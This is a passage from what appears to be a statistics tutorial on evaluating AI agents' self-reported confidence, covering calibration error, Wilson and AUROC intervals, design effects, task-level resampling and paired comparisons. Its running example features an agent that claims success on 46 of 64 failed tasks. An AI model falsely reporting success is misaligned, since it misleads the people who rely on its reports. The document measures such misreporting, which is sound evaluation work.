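Bootstrap intervals for ECE can be very inaccurate. Suppose a calibrated agent, whose true ECE is 0, has a measured ECE of 0.10 by chance. Resampling adds more noise, so the resampled ECEs average about 0.14, and the interval will almost never contain 0. Sun and colleagues found in simulations that bootstrap intervals contained the true error too rarely, especially when that error was small.

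Their own interval starts from a bias-corrected estimate of squared ECE. They show that the random error of this estimate shrinks at different rates for calibrated and miscalibrated models, so no single width formula works for both. Their method therefore includes 0 in the interval whenever the estimate is small enough to be consistent with perfect calibration. The theory assumes independent attempts and confidence values spread over the whole range, so it does not cover an agent that uses only 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The simulation test is safer for such an agent.

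### Rates of false claims

The agent in the running example claimed success on 46 of its 64 failures, or 72%. The *Wilson interval* gives a range for the underlying rate. With an observed rate *r*, *n* cases and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

which here runs from 0.60 to 0.81. Unlike the simpler *r* ± 1.96√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), it never extends below 0 or above 1, and it still has a sensible width when the observed rate is 0 or 1.

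The width of the confidence interval for an agent's false-claim rate depends on the number of failures, not the number of attempts. An agent that completes 95 of 100 tasks has only five failures. If it claims success on four of them, the interval runs from 38% to 96%.

If an agent makes no false claims of success in *n* failed tasks, the *rule of three* gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/*n* on its false-claim rate. An agent with a false-claim rate of *q* would make no false claims in *n* failures with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. With no false claims in 64 failures, the true rate could still be almost 5%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 failures with no false claims, and an agent that fails 10% of the time would need about 3,000 tasks to produce that many failures.

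The same rule limits what a risk-coverage curve can show. An operator who wants evidence that accepted work fails at most 5% of the time needs at least 60 accepted tasks with no failures. At 50% coverage, the benchmark needs at least 120 tasks.

### AUROC

Hanley and McNeil published an approximate standard error for AUROC in 1982. Writing *A* for the AUROC, *S* for the number of successes and *F* for the number of failures,

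SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*S* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*F* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*S* × *F*),

where *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) approximates the chance that two random successes both rank above one failure, and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*) the chance that one success ranks above two failures.

GPT-5.2-Codex had an AUROC of 0.62 before starting work, with 35 successes and 65 failures. Then *Q*₁ = 0.449 and *Q*₂ = 0.475, and

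SE² = (0.236 + 34 × 0.065 + 64 × 0.090) / 2,275 = 0.0036.

The standard error is 0.06, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.74. Kaddour and colleagues published a bootstrap interval of 0.50 to 0.75. So 100 tasks are barely enough to distinguish this agent's forecasts from guesses.

The half-width of the confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so reducing it from 0.12 to 0.05 would take about 550 tasks with the same success rate. The interval for AUROC also widens when the numbers of successes and failures are unequal. For an AUROC of 0.75 on 100 tasks, the half-width is about 0.10 if 50 attempts succeed and 0.18 if 95 do.

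The next table applies these calculations to benchmarks of different sizes. It assumes one attempt per task, a success rate of about 35%, and an agent whose errors vary as much as those in the running example.

| Tasks | ECE of a calibrated agent, ten bins | Overconfidence gap | Brier score | Share of failures claimed as successes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | ± 0.13 | ± 0.09 | ± 0.15 | ± 0.17 |
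| 100 | 0.10 | ± 0.09 | ± 0.06 | ± 0.11 | ± 0.12 |
| 200 | 0.07 | ± 0.06 | ± 0.04 | ± 0.08 | ± 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | ± 0.03 | ± 0.02 | ± 0.03 | ± 0.04 |

A gap of 0.38 is obvious even with 50 tasks. Most published differences in AUROC between agents or prompts are much smaller than the half-widths in the right-hand column.

### Repeated attempts are worth less than new tasks

An agent that solves a task once will probably solve it again, so a second attempt at the same task gives less information than an attempt at a new one. The *design effect* measures the loss. If the evaluator makes *k* attempts at each task, and the outcomes of two attempts at the same task have a correlation of *ρ*, the design effect is

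1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*.

Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent attempts. With five attempts per task and a correlation of 0.7, the design effect is 3.8, so 100 attempts are as informative as about 26 independent ones. In the running example, the correlation is 0.75, which lowers that number to 25.

Intervals calculated without accounting for this are about half as wide as they should be. In the right-hand column of the table below, each task counts as one observation.

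| Metric | Value | 95% half-width, attempts treated as independent | 95% half-width, by task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Overconfidence gap | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Brier score | 0.352 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| AUROC | 0.678 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Share of claims that are false | 0.575 | 0.11 | 0.23 |

The agent's AUROC looked clearly better than chance, but with the wider interval it might not be. The overconfidence survives.

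The Wilson interval for the false-claim rate (46 of 64 failures) also has to widen. The 64 failures come from only 15 tasks, and the agent makes the same claim on every attempt at a task, so they give about as much information as 14 independent failures. The interval widens from 0.60–0.81 to about 0.46–0.89. With so few independent failures, an agent that made no false claims on these tasks could still have a false-claim rate as high as about 20%.

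### Resampling whole tasks

The bootstrap can account for repeated attempts at the same task if it resamples tasks instead of attempts. Suvarna and colleagues provide a good example. They compared two small language models with the much larger GLM-5.2 and recorded up to 32 attempts by each model at every task. Before the attempts, they showed each model the task description five times, asked it to estimate its probability of success each time, and averaged the estimates.

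To get an interval for the 100-task benchmark, the procedure draws 100 tasks at random with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. It includes each drawn task's stated confidence and all its attempts, then computes the metric on this new set. It repeats this 1,000 times, and the interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results.

With 32 attempts at each of 100 tasks, each model has 3,200 outcomes, which would be equivalent to about 141 independent ones if the correlation between attempts at the same task were 0.7. On this benchmark, mean stated confidence exceeded the success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 22 and 38 for the small models. If those gaps vary from task to task as much as in the running example, the confidence interval around each has a half-width of about 8 points. The intervals around 13 and 38 don't overlap,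 but those around 13 and 22 do, so the difference between those two needs further analysis.

Resampling tasks assumes that the tasks are independent. If a benchmark takes ten tasks from each of ten code repositories, an agent may do well or badly on a whole repository, so the evaluator should resample repositories instead of tasks. Intervals from only 10 or 20 tasks or repositories also tend to be somewhat too narrow. Resampling doesn't remove the upward bias of ECE, because the new samples contain extra noise.

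Hathidara computed confidence intervals by resampling tasks for agents acting live and single steps for recorded attempts. Hathidara warns that the intervals from resampling steps understate the uncertainty because all steps of an attempt share one outcome. The overlapping intervals in the WebShop comparison of six confidence rewards should therefore be even wider.

Resampling the evaluation data does not show how the results would change if the agent were trained again. When Hathidara repeated a training run with a different random seed, the AUROC went from 0.613 to 0.676 with one training method and from 0.801 to 0.876 with another. Supporting a claim about a training method therefore requires several trained agents as well as enough tasks.

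### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

If two agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should compute the difference between their scores on each task and find an interval for the average difference. Much of the variation between easy and hard tasks then cancels.

In the running example, the prompt that lowers the agent's confidence from 0.9 to 0.3 on tasks 6 to 10 reduces the overconfidence gap from 0.38 to 0.23. Treating the two gaps as independent gives a difference of 0.15 ± 0.22, which could easily be chance. But the per-task difference is exactly 0 on 15 tasks and 0.6 on the other five, and using these paired differences narrows the interval to 0.15 ± 0.12, which excludes 0.

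Hathidara's live agents show the same effect. Pooled AUROC over the first three steps was 0.689 (interval 0.640 to 0.733) before training and 0.737 (interval 0.684 to 0.783) after training with one of the calibration rewards. The intervals overlap heavily, and treating them as independent would give a difference of 0.048 ± 0.07. Resampling the shared tasks gave an interval for the difference of 0.002 to 0.086, which just excludes 0.

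Overlapping intervals are poor evidence that two agents perform equally well. Kaddour and colleagues call their differences in AUROC non-significant because the separate intervals are wide, but the estimates are based on the same attempts, so paired intervals might be narrower. Pairing can't help much when few tasks contribute to the comparison, as in Hathidara's comparisons of within-task AUROC, which used only 7 to 13 tasks.

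### More tasks or more attempts

With a budget of 100 attempts and a correlation of 0.7, spreading the attempts over more tasks pays off quickly.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Equivalent independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 50 | 2 | 59 |
| 20 | 5 | 26 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 |

Adding attempts to a fixed set of tasks soon stops helping much. With 20 tasks and a correlation of 0.7, five attempts per task are equivalent to 26 independent attempts, and unlimited attempts would be equivalent to only 20/0.7 ≈ 29. Repetition helps more when the correlation is lower. With 100 tasks and a correlation of 0.2, going from one attempt per task to five raises the equivalent number from 100 to 278.

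Estimating the correlation or the typical size of the errors on single tasks requires at least two attempts per task, though, so 50 tasks with two attempts each may be a better use of 100 attempts than it appears from the table.

All this assumes that the evaluator wants to know how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind. If the agent will be run repeatedly on exactly these 20 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, and only the variation between attempts matters. The success rate in the running example is then 0.36 ± 0.05, compared with ± 0.19 for similar tasks in general.

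### Recalibrating and testing on the same tasks

In the running example, recalibration gave the agent a skill of 0.11, but the new values were scored on the same outcomes used to fit them. Holding out some of the data gives a fairer result only if the evaluator holds out whole tasks.

| Data used to fit the values for each attempt | Recalibrated Brier score | Constant report | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
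| All 100 attempts | 0.206 | 0.230 | 0.11 |
| The other 99 attempts | 0.218 | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Attempts at the other 19 tasks | 0.252 | 0.250 | −0.01 |

When the evaluator leaves out a single attempt at task 1, the other four attempts, all successful, still count toward the recalibrated value for 0.9. When the evaluator leaves out the whole task, only 20 of the remaining 45 attempts at 0.9 are successes, so the value falls from 0.5 to 0.44. The apparent skill disappears when whole tasks are left out. Twenty tasks are too few to show that this agent's recalibrated reports would beat a constant on a new task, even though 100 attempts seemed to show it.

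### Choices made after seeing the results

An evaluator who tries several prompts and reports the best one's score will overstate how good that prompt is. Suppose ten prompts all have a true AUROC of 0.62, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.06. If their errors are independent, the highest of the ten measurements will average about 0.71. The inflation is smaller, but still present, when all the prompts run on the same tasks, because their errors are partly shared. Testing the chosen prompt on fresh tasks removes the inflation.

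Evaluators may also be tempted to choose bins and confidence thresholds after seeing the results. Fixing them in advance prevents this, but a fixed number of bins may miss errors that a finer or coarser division would show. Lee and colleagues use several bin widths at once, compare each result with what perfect calibration would produce, and reject the hypothesis of perfect calibration if any result is too high. The cut-off has to be stricter than for a single test because more comparisons make a high result by chance more likely. In the simulation test, an evaluator can find the right cut-off by applying the same set of bin widths to every simulated data set.

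Before the live experiments, Hathidara fixed the main metric, the criterion for success and, for most of the trained agents, the rule for choosing which saved version to evaluate. But the results include about 100 paired differences, so even if training had changed nothing, about five of their 95% intervals would exclude 0 on average.
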